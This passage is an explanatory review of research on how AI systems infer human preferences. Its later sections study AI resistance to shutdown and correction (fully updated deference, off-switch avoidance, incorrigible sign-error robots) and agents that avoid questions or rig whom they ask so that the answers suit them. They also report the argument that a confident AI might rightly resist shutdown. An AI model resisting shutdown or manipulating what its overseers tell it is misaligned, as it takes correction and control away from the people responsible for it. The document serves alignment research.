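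A person and an assistant could perhaps develop a shared code through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for games that repeat many times. In the long run, the pair get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have produced. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The guarantee holds only if the person also follows a prescribed algorithm. The assistant must also see how much reward each round produced, but a real assistant rarely gets such a clear measure of how pleased someone is.

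Assistance games are also hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ, but planning over all the beliefs it might come to hold takes an enormous amount of computing. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation exponentially and extended the method to people who choose according to the noisy-choice model. In their test, a person and a robot make either a sandwich or tomato soup together, and the person cannot say which. Both recipes use meat but only the soup uses tomato, so the robot can infer the recipe if the person prepares a tomato, but not if they prepare meat. The simulated people sometimes chose a worse action because it was a clearer signal, and the robot served them better as a result. For years,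 such games had at most around ten possible sets of preferences, until *AssistanceZero* (2025) tackled one with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

### Other kinds of evidence

People reveal what they want in many ways besides doing a task while a robot watches. Jeon, Milli and Dragan fit most of them into the noisy-choice model by asking what else the person could have done.

| Evidence | What the person chose from | What a robot can infer |
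|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task | This way is among the best |
| Comparison | Two behaviours someone showed them | The one they picked is better |
| Correction | Every push they could have given the robot | The new motion is better than what other pushes would have produced |
| Switching off | Stopping the robot or letting it go on | Stopping was better than what came next |
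| Words | Every instruction they could have given | Behaviour that fits this instruction is better |
| State of the world | Every state they could have left things in | They worked to produce or keep this one |

A demonstration usually carries more information than a comparison because the person chose from many more options. Suppose Alice compares two routes to a door, one over a rug and one around it. Her answer shows how she feels about the rug, but not whether she wants the robot to reach the door. If she walks the route herself, she could go anywhere in the room, so stopping at the door is evidence that she wants the robot to go there. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most useful evidence early on, and comparisons became more useful later for settling details.

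A robot can also interpret instructions by considering what else the person could have said. Standing still forever would obey "do not go into the water", but anyone who wanted that would have told the robot to stay put, so the speaker probably wants it to go somewhere. The kind of feedback a person chooses is also evidence. If Alice reaches for the off switch when she could have nudged the robot's arm, the robot was probably doing something a nudge would not have fixed.

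The weakness is that the robot usually has to guess what the alternatives were. If the café had run out of coffee, the robot couldn't infer from Alice's three cups of tea that she prefers tea to coffee.

A written goal can also be evidence of what people value. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation describes a designer who writes a reward function for a robot crossing grass and dirt, without thinking about lava because there is none where the robot trains. A robot that took the reward function literally would drive across any lava it encountered. The robot can instead treat the reward function as something the designer chose because it worked in training. Reward functions that heavily penalize lava would have worked there just as well as those that ignore it, so the robot remains unsure about lava. In his simulations, robots that combined this uncertainty with cautious planning mostly avoided lava.

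The state of the world is the least obvious source of information about what people value. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a robot enters a room where Alice has been living and finds a fragile vase intact in the middle of the floor, she has probably been walking around it. Their algorithm considers the ways Alice could have acted before the robot arrived and favours reward functions that make the present state a likely result.

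They tested it in five small simulated worlds. In one, the robot was told only to reach a door, and it went around the vase. In another it had no orders, but it saw apples in a basket near some trees and began to pick more. Two rival methods that penalise changes to the world left the apples on the trees. In a third world, Alice had used up one of two batteries to keep a toy train running. The robot kept the train running, but it also inferred that she disliked batteries, since that would explain the missing one equally well.

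The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She had never had to avoid it, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it on the way to its own goal. Unlike a robot in a real house, the algorithm in these tests also started with a complete account of how each world worked and a ready-made list of what might matter, such as the number of broken vases.

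### Learning from human feedback

The comparisons that Jeon and colleagues describe are also the main material for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that no rules determine whether an answer was helpful in the way that the rules of Go determine who won, so developers have to learn a reward function from human data. Sun and van der Schaar therefore treat this training as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning differs from imitation, in which a model copies what people do without estimating a reward. A language model is imitating people when it learns to predict text.

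The scoring network that developers train on people's choices between two answers is called a reward model. It gives each answer a score r, and developers fit it on the assumption that

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the noisy-choice formula for two options, with β folded into the scores. Next they train the language model to maximise

average of r(x, y) − k · D

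where x is a request and y is the model's answer. D measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this stage of training, and k sets how heavily that movement counts against it.

Uncertainty is usually lost between those two formulas. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that standard reward models give each answer a single score with no indication of how reliable it is, although they are trained on only a small sample of what people might ask. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes a standard method that uses the score in training as a fixed number. The observer of Alice's tea kept two hypotheses and gave the less likely one a probability of 0.2 per cent. If a developer fitted a single score to the same three cups with no other constraint, the best fit would imply that she would never choose coffee.

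Some researchers want to put the uncertainty back. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to choose which comparisons to show people next. But tracking uncertainty doesn't necessarily make a system cautious. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* shows that one standard Bayesian way of averaging over possible scores favors answers whose scores are uncertain. Suppose an answer's true score is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Its average is 1, but with the method's parameter k set to 1, the method values it at about 1.43, so the model would prefer it to an answer that certainly scores 1.2.

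Even when training uses uncertainty to decide what to ask, the questions go to the people who rate answers, before the model is released. Alice makes her request after that. The two formulas reward the model for checking with her first only if the raters preferred answers that checked with the user.

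## Can behaviour alone reveal what people value?

The observer of Alice's tea did not know which drink she preferred, but it did know that she usually took the one she liked more and made mistakes at a fixed rate. Nobody knows this much about how a real person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when an AI has to work out from the same behaviour both what a person wants and how well they go about getting it.

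They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns wants into actions, so it contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. Applying one to the other gives the person's behaviour:

p(R) = π

To set aside any shortage of data, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows all of π, which lists what the person would do in every situation. The observer can therefore already predict the person perfectly and would learn nothing from watching further.

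### One behaviour, several explanations

Suppose Alice sets her alarm for six every night so that she can go running, and every morning she turns it off and goes back to sleep. Most people would say that she wants to get fit and is weak-willed at six o'clock. Three other explanations fit everything she does equally well:

- Alice is perfectly rational, and doing exactly what she does is what she wants. Her reward function gives 1 to each action she takes and 0 to all others.
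- Alice is perfectly anti-rational. Her reward function gives −1 to each action she takes and 0 to all others, and she always picks the worst option.
- Alice has no preferences. Her reward function gives 0 to everything, and she simply follows this routine.

These explanations call for different help. If Alice is weak-willed, an assistant might put the alarm on the far side of the room. If she is rational, it should leave the alarm alone. If she is anti-rational, it should stop her from doing whatever she is about to do.

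Any reward function is compatible with what Alice does, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs her policy π. Observing her behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner. Without such an assumption, whatever the AI does on her behalf, there is some reward function it cannot exclude under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

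This is worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where several reward functions explain the same rational behaviour. An observer can resolve much of that ambiguity by watching a rational person in enough different surroundings. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

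Scientists deal with a similar problem all the time, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data. They usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. An AI could do the same, measuring the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, in three steps:

1. A program that produces a planner and a reward function needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner", to produce the behaviour. So the behaviour takes hardly more code than the simplest explanation of it.
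2. A program that produces the behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three strange explanations, such as "give one point to whatever this program does".
3. The strange explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.

The sensible explanation also has to record which of Alice's actions are mistakes and how bad each one is, which takes a lot of information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people valued would have to say how much of each price was error. Judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures, between people and even in the same person from day to day, which suggests that the behaviour does not settle it. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part as a conjecture.

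Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If you start with the sensible explanation and reverse both the sign of the reward function and the way the planner responds to it, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few characters. So even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, simplicity would barely favour it over one in which Alice wants the opposite of everything she seems to want.

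The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, but only if they already knew that explanation.

### How people manage it

Alice's friends have no trouble understanding why she uses an alarm clock, yet the proof applies to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" cover which wants are likely and which ways of pursuing them are roughly sensible. If researchers could find a small set of them, a machine might be able to infer the rest from data.

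Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose resource rationality for this role. It holds that people make good use of limited time and brainpower, so many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts. A habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. An observer who assumed this would think it unlikely that Alice works hard to find the worst option. It would also give more weight to decisions she had thought about for longer, such as the plan she made in the evening, than to what she did half asleep.

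Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the related idea that human biases were the best use of limited thought in our ancestors' environment. They thought this idea extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as what evolution selects for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version avoids that objection because it makes no claim about where goals come from. It is still an assumption about people, and it may be wrong about some of them.

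### When the assumption is slightly wrong

Misspecification, a mismatch between the AI's model of people and how people really choose, can produce confident but false conclusions. Suppose the drinks machine at Alice's office offers tea and coffee, but the coffee side is broken. Alice prefers coffee but drinks tea every day because it is all she can get. An observer who doesn't know about the fault makes the same calculation as before, so after three cups it puts the odds that she prefers tea at 403 to 1. After 20 cups the odds are more than 10¹⁷ to 1. They should still be even, since she would have drunk tea whichever she preferred. An assistant that trusted this conclusion would have no reason to get the machine repaired.

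More data made the error worse. If the observer instead starts with a 5 per cent doubt about whether the machine has coffee, it is 93 per cent sure after three cups that Alice prefers tea, but only 71 per cent sure after 20 cups and 53 per cent after 40. Someone with a real choice would have taken a coffee by then, if only by mistake, so the unbroken run of tea suggests that the machine is faulty. This correction works because the observer is certain how often Alice makes mistakes. If she might never make them, 40 cups of tea, or even 4,000, fit a firm taste for tea just as well as a broken machine. The same cups would fit equally well if Alice pressed the left-hand button every morning out of habit.

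In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. By the sixth day, an inference program that allowed only for random slips assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the program attributed the whole episode to randomness and returned to roughly its starting estimate. A second program allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring. So a machine can learn a bias along with a preference if its designers include that bias among the possibilities.

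Their other examples are about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting their passwords may appear to enjoy resetting them. Long-term plans are especially easy to misread. If a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something on day 100, the theory that they like boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A theory that gets the goal right but makes small errors elsewhere could easily score lower.

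Whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred values depends on which part of the model is wrong, as Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all possible behaviour in the same order, to 1, where they rank it in opposite orders. An error in the rationality parameter β does no harm on this measure, because with enough data the observer still gets the ranking right. The error only changes how quickly the observer becomes sure, as it did with the tea.

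The discount rate sets how much less a person cares about later rewards. If an observer assumes even a slightly wrong rate, no standard method can guarantee that the inferred reward function will be within 0.5 of the true one. For example, a person who discounts at exactly 5 per cent a year is indifferent between 100 units now and 105 next year. Their reward function can include any number of such swaps, of any size, without affecting what they do, so an observer who assumes 5 per cent cannot tell whether the swaps are there. If the real rate is 5.1 per cent, the swaps are no longer neutral, and large ones can outweigh everything else in the reward function. Published estimates of human discount rates vary by far more than 0.1 percentage points. Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for errors about how actions lead to outcomes.

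These are worst cases, because the proof allows reward functions to contain enormous swaps that no real person is likely to care about. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such functions beforehand might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward function isn't ruled out too. They also recommend combining behaviour with other sources of data. They report that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found some errors about which options a person had to be catastrophic.

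### People who are still finding out what they like

All of these methods assume that Alice knows what she likes, even if she acts on it badly, but often she won't know. Someone arranging a new desk tries one layout after another to see what works, and a robot that treated each layout as a preference would learn the wrong thing.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied this in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, using a standard puzzle about learning by trial and error. A player faces several slot machines that pay out at different unknown rates and wants to win as often as possible. In their version, the player asks for a machine each round, a robot decides which one to use, and the player sees whether it paid. The robot sees only the requests.

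The researchers simulated games with four slot machines and 50 rounds, using five learning strategies in place of real people. For each strategy, they trained one robot to account for how the player learned, and compared it with a second robot that assumed the player already knew the best machine and sometimes chose another by mistake. The first robot improved the result for all four strategies that had room for improvement, by between 0.6 and 3.75 wins. The second robot left four of the five strategies worse off than with no help. With its help, a player who mostly chose whichever machine had done best so far had nearly four fewer wins. For three of the strategies, treating five early requests as an expert's choices gave a worse estimate of the payout rates than the robot had before it saw any requests.

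Chan and colleagues also prove that this mistake can become permanent. Suppose the robot always uses the machine the player has asked for most often, and the player always asks for the one that has paid best so far. After a few unlucky rounds, both can settle on the wrong machine and never try the better one again.

Players who learned well alone were not always the easiest to help. One simple strategy is to stay with a machine after a win and switch after a loss. A player using it alone keeps returning to bad machines. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last round was a win, so it can do the learning for both of them. Together they won 3.5 fewer times than a player who always used the best machine, compared with 3.2 fewer for the best unassisted strategy. In a variant where the robot could either act or let the player act, it learned to try things on the player's behalf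 first, then watch what the player chose, then act on what it had seen.

However, a robot has to know how the person learns, and a wrong theory of learning could also do harm. Chan and colleagues call for research into the strategies real people use.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer about someone's preferences just by watching their choices. In their example, a film service's user samples many genres before settling on thrillers. If the service assumes only that the user's choices improve until they are nearly as good as possible on average, it can identify the user's favourite genre but nothing else. The user might be indifferent to all other films or like them almost as much as thrillers, so the service cannot predict whether they would enjoy anything else when the thrillers run out.

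The service can recover all of Alice's preferences under the stronger assumption that her estimates of each genre become accurate and she keeps choosing by the noisy-choice formula. When she occasionally picks comedy or horror by mistake, those choices show how the two compare, and so which is her second choice. This works only if her mistakes follow the formula, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that the formula does not capture the limits of human reasoning.

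In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Van der Laan and colleagues showed that an observer can identify a person's reward function exactly if it already knows some way of behaving that earns zero reward on average in every situation. Knowing this fixes the zero point of the scale, but it is a fact about what the person values, and the observer has to learn it from something other than the person's choices.

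### Telling a bias from a preference

Alice may also misjudge her own experiences. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who tries several options and learns from how each turns out, but sometimes perceives a failure as a success or the reverse. Suppose Alice remembers 40 per cent of her bad restaurant meals as good ones. If half the meals at a restaurant are good, she will remember 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70 per cent of them as good. She will choose restaurants exactly as an unbiased diner would in a town where meals really were good as often as she remembers. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of data on her choices can distinguish the two cases. In their simulations, no method they applied to the choices did better than a coin toss.

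The proof depends on the observer seeing only choices. An observer that also saw how the meals turned out could tell the biased diner from the unbiased one. This supports the reply that several kinds of evidence together can reveal what people value even when one kind can't.

Intervening can also help, at least with confirmation bias. In their model, a person with this bias dismisses bad results more readily the surer they are that an option is good. If the observer makes a favourite option fail several times in a row, an unbiased person gives it up, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, biased and unbiased people became easy to tell apart after 16 rounds if the observer could force them to keep choosing the option, and after 27 if it had to wait for them to choose it.

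The test does not work for every bias. If Alice always recognises a bad meal but misses some of the good ones, arranged failures won't reveal her bias, because she perceives them just as an unbiased diner would. Nobody has shown whether watching alone could detect confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues warn against using the method as it stands, since few people would tolerate 16 failures in a row. They also want a strict ban on faking outcomes. An assistant could more reasonably ask Alice to try somewhere new, or show her what she wrote about her last visit.

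### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that even a perfect record of someone's preferences would be the wrong target. Preferring one option to another only means ranking it higher. People build these rankings from reasons and values such as honesty, health or beauty, and an AI that learns only the rankings can't tell how they should extend to a new case. Like Benavoli and colleagues, they think people cannot always rank their options, such as when choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a secure country with no political freedom.

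They accept that a single score works well enough for narrow tasks, such as travel planning, where people readily trade one value against another. So Rob may be able to book a hotel by learning how Alice weighs comfort against cost. They object to using a single score for an assistant that works across her whole life, because a score she gave in one setting is weak evidence of what she would want in another.

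Alice's preferences will also change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people have preferences at several levels and over several time spans, and partly form them while dealing with an AI. A system that serves what Alice wants now could work against commitments that matter more to her in the long run. If she takes up running and a year later thinks it was a waste of time, her behaviour in the two years will suggest conflicting preferences, and neither year's data will show which the assistant should serve.

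Alice's choices also affect other people. Her alarm wakes her partner, who would like her to give up the six o'clock run. An AI could add up everyone's preferences and maximise the total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the calculation is intractable, that it gives people a reason to misreport what they want, and that the total may not match what is good for anyone or what they would accept as fair. They propose instead that the people affected negotiate and agree on standards for each AI system to follow, suited to its role. A household assistant might then have rules about noise before seven that neither partner could override alone.

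With this approach, the assistant would not have to rank whole lives, but it would still have to find out what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person being helped. An assistant that meets the standards of a good assistant will therefore face the alarm clock problem again, though with agreed limits on what it may do if it gets the answer wrong.

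### Would a more intelligent observer do better?

Armstrong and Mindermann say that current methods cannot establish a reasonable reward function for a person "no matter how powerful they become". More intelligence usually improves predictions, but the three strange explanations of Alice already predict her perfectly, so better predictions would not rule them out.

A more intelligent observer would still avoid many of the other errors. It might notice that the coffee machine was broken, better estimate how Alice discounts the future, or think of a test that did not ruin 16 of her dinners. It would also know a good deal about the assumptions people share, because people constantly write about who wanted what and who made a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may already have learned roughly what many value words mean from such writing. Such a model could predict that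 Alice will say she wishes she had got up, and that her friends will agree.

But to an observer with no assumptions about people, what Alice says is only more behaviour. On the anti-rational explanation, she says she wants to run because that is the worst thing she could say. Intelligence alone gives the observer no reason to reject this explanation. The observer's designers or training must lead it to treat her words as evidence of what she wants. Greater intelligence can then help it work out when she is mistaken, joking or half asleep.

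## Could an AI that learns from people stop listening, or shape what it hears?

Suppose an AI assistant treats what its user, Alice, says as evidence of what she wants. This gives it a reason to listen only while it can still learn from her. Once it thinks it has learned enough, it may do what it believes she wants whether or not she agrees. It may also ask only questions whose answers are likely to suit it, or influence her to want something easier to provide.

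### When the AI has learned enough

In the off-switch game, an AI that is unsure of its goal has a reason to let people shut it down, because they know something about the goal that it doesn't. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out Yudkowsky's objection that the AI would do better to learn the goal from people and then pursue it without them.

In the worked example, an AI believes that one of three goals, U₁, U₂ or U₃, is right, and at first considers them equally likely. No single outcome scores well on all three. The AI also believes that people, left to themselves, would bring about a fairly good outcome by the standard of whichever goal is right. It comes to favour U₁ and begins to pursue it. Then it sees its programmers heading for the off switch, concludes that U₁ is wrong, and considers U₂ and U₃ equally likely.

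For example, suppose that the AI can score 100 on any one goal if it scores 0 on the others, and that people could score 60 on the right goal without its help.

| What the AI does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Carries on with U₁ | 0 |
| Switches to U₂, or to U₃ | 50 |
| Divides its effort between U₂ and U₃ | 50 |
| Shuts down and leaves matters to people | 60 |
| Avoids shutdown, finds out which goal is right, then pursues it | 100, minus the cost of finding out |

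If the AI couldn't find out people's goal before acting, it would shut down, even though it thinks people are much worse than it is at achieving any goal. More uncertainty would make shutdown even better compared with guessing. If 100 goals were equally likely, a guess would be worth only 1. But finding out first would still be worth 100 minus whatever the AI loses by finding out, so the AI prefers to stay on whenever that loss is less than 40. The off-switch theorem doesn't cover the option of finding out first.

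An AI can have a reason to avoid being shut down even before it has learned much, if it foresees that it will one day know enough to act alone.

One possible remedy discussed on Arbital is to make the AI believe that observing people will never settle which goal is right. But the AI was willing to shut down only because it expected people to pursue the right goal afterwards. If their behaviour reflects that goal, the AI can learn from it; otherwise, it has no reason to shut down. An AI whose doubts no evidence could settle would eventually act on the average of the goals it still considered possible, as if that average were a fixed goal.

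### Is this a problem if the AI is right?

The AI in the example resists shutdown because it estimates that it would score 100 and people would score 60. If it has the right goal and its estimates are correct, people are better off because it resists.

One can even argue that a rational learner shouldn't be expected to defer to people forever. If someone keeps changing their orders for no reason, those orders are poor evidence of what they want, and a good learner will eventually notice. On this view, people who correct the AI only for good reasons will keep all the influence they need. If the AI is a billion to one sure of its goal and then sees calm, well-informed people become frightened and run for the off switch, it ought to suspect that the right goal was never among those it considered.

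Ordinary Bayesian updating only moves probability between hypotheses the agent already has, so it doesn't lead the agent to suspect that one is missing. Designers would have to give the AI some way to notice that they had left one out.

The first reply also leaves out why people wanted an off switch, which was to protect them if the learning went wrong. Designers who knew how to write a learning procedure that would reach the right answer given enough evidence would not need the AI to defer. Without such a procedure, making the AI uncertain only delays it from acting on a wrong answer. The delay may still be useful if research on human preferences can stay far enough ahead of AI that each system's best guess is good enough to act on.

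Russell and Yudkowsky debated this question in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The post imagines an AI whose learning has gone so wrong that it wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its makers argue that it should let them switch it off because it doesn't yet know which colour that is. The AI instead asks them, learns that the colour is red, and makes red paperclips.

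Russell objected that an AI could be certain of such a terrible goal only if its prior gave every better goal zero probability. He added that if the prior excluded the true goal but included one that was 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. He also rejected the complaint that learning values only moves the difficulty elsewhere, arguing that writing down a method for finding square roots is real progress over guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number.

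Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he pointed out that an AI stops gathering evidence when gathering more is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain what people prefer. He expects that by then, any rule people can now state would have led the AI far from human values. The AI would also resist attempts to correct the rule, as an agent with a fixed goal would.

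Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two sides disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. The coffee machine example shows that this is possible. The observer didn't know the machine was broken, so every cup of tea made it more certain, wrongly, that the person preferred tea. Neither side has shown how large such errors would be in practice.

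### Should a robot do as it is told?

An AI may start overruling people long before it has finished learning. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order in every round and chooses whether to follow it. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know how much the person cares about each feature of an action, such as speed or noise. It learns this from the orders, which are usually good but sometimes mistaken, as in the noisy-choice model.

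"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that blind obedience is the best policy only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise, a robot that works out the person's preferences from all their orders so far will do better on average. As it learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows an order only when that order is the best one. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, but the gain takes longer because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

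These results assume that the robot has the right model of the person. Suppose Alice tells a robot to take the long way round the house because the baby is asleep, but the robot has no concept of noise. It treats her order as a mistake and takes the short way past the cot. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and could leave people worse off than blind obedience would. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with exactly the right ones, because their models allowed for more possible reasons for an order, but they still outperformed blind obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

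How the robot learns also matters. A robot can adopt whichever preferences make the person's orders most likely, without using a prior. It will then follow the person's first order as long as some possible set of preferences would make that order the best. Its behavior also doesn't change if its designers misjudge how often people make mistakes. A robot that averages over all the possible preferences does best when its model is right, but its prior can outweigh a person's first order, and misjudging how often people make mistakes can change what it does.

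Milli and colleagues use the first method to test whether a robot's model is missing something. The robot begins by obeying every order for a set period, which was ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it checks whether it would have done the same thing if that order were its only information about the person. If it often wouldn't have, its model probably lacks a feature that matters to the person, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test helped robots whose models lacked features and didn't hurt the others' performance in the long run. The researchers want robots to eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but think that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

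Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a broken robot can pass this test. Suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, gives both the same label, and always performs the bad one when it acts for itself. During the trial period, the person's order looks the same to the robot every time, so the robot predicts it perfectly. If the good action was shutting down, no order would ever make the robot stop once it started acting for itself.

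### A minus sign in the wrong place

Carey's main examples concern a simpler fault. A robot can take a safe action, which is worth 1 to the person, or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. The person knows which group they are in and can tell the robot what to do. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it counts the −50 as 54.

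The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it thinks that action is better for both groups. It may still correctly infer from the person's order which group they are in. In 5 per cent of cases the person loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The person can't make up for that, because no other outcome is worth more than 2. Even with the best possible instructions, the average is about −1.05.

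An off switch partway along the risky path doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The robot treats the order to shut down as more information about the person, and under its faulty reward function no such information could make stopping worthwhile. If designers force the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else. The average result is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

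That works only if the robot can't avoid the switch. A faulty robot that finds a way round it will take that route. Carey considers two ways of paying it not to:

- Designers could give the robot a large reward for shutting down. Robots that work properly would then shut down too, so the person would get nothing from any of them.
- Designers could compensate the robot with exactly what it expected to earn by carrying on. This works if the detour costs the robot even slightly more than the direct path, but fails if the detour earns it slightly more. The robot might, for instance, find another use for the hardware in the off switch.

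The off-switch theorem does not apply here because it assumes the robot's beliefs about the person are accurate. Carey thinks relying on this assumption misses the point of a shutdown button, which is to work when everything else has failed. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would still work if the rest of the system contained serious errors.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes rewriting a goal so that the agent always does slightly better by letting people update it, however certain it is of that goal. Each action comes in two versions, one that accepts updates and one that rejects them. Both receive the score that the action would earn if the agent rejected updates, and the accepting version also gets a small bonus. The agent receives its score as soon as it chooses, before it acts, and gives no weight to any later score, so it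 can't gain by avoiding an update. A sign error in the bonus would defeat this scheme too, but engineers could check one bonus far more easily than a whole model of what people want.

### Questions an AI would rather not ask

An AI might also keep learning from people but try to control what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that thinks it equally likely that the right thing to do is bake cakes or kill people. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths, so it can expect to score more points by killing. It can also ask its programmers which is right, and will fully accept their answer.

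Suppose the designers made the agent judge its future actions by its present values, which give half a point for each cake and half a point for each death. If it asks and hears "cake", it will make one cake, which it now values at 0.5 points. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5 points. Asking is worth 1 point on average. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5 points, so it prefers not to ask.

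The designers can correct this by having the agent judge each future action by the values it will hold when it acts. Baking one cake after hearing "cake" is then worth 1, and causing three deaths after hearing "death" is worth 3. Asking is worth 2 on average, so the agent asks.

The corrected agent can still go wrong if it already knows that the answer will be "cake". Asking would be worth 1, because the agent would then value only cakes and make one. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because its values stay evenly divided between cake and death until someone gives the answer. So it avoids asking and kills three people. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would have a strong incentive to ask, since hearing "cake" would be worth 3.

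A Bayesian agent's beliefs about facts, by contrast, already take into account the evidence it expects to see. Someone who knows that tomorrow's forecast will say rain already expects rain, and gains nothing by avoiding the forecast. Armstrong proposes the same requirement for values, and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each set of values later must equal the probability it gives that set now. An agent that knew the answer would be "cake" would then already value only cakes.

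An agent can meet this requirement and still prefer not to learn which option is right. Suppose it can produce three of whichever option is easy or one of the other, but doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easy. It will find out before it acts, so it plans to produce three of the easy option, which has a one-half chance of being right, for an expected value of 1.5. Then someone offers to reveal that the hard option is the right one. After hearing this, the agent would produce only one item, worth 1, so it would rather not be told. Yet the agent gives cakes a probability of one half throughout, so it meets the requirement. To close this loophole, the requirement has to hold given every fact the agent might learn, such as which option is easy. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that satisfies this.

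He also describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its values change, its designers adjust its score to cancel any gain or loss it expects from the change. The agent then has no reason to hurry the change or prevent it, but it also has no reason to seek out better values, and it will sacrifice anything it might value later for the slightest gain according to its present values.

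An agent that wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired, or asking leading questions. It could also exploit the fact that people judge similar cases differently. Many accept diverting a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of several, but not pushing someone in front of it to stop it. The agent could ask about whichever case produced the answer it wanted to generalise.

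### Rigging the answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. The child will earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", but only 1 if it is "doctor". How far the child can exploit this difference depends on what the parents would say.

If the parents always agree on a career, the answer is settled before the child asks either of them. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable, because the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the learner cannot change. But if the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. The process is then riggable, because the learner can steer it towards the reward function that is easier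 to satisfy.

The test for rigging is to average the reward functions the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. A process is unriggable if the average

Σₕ P(h | π) · E[R | h]

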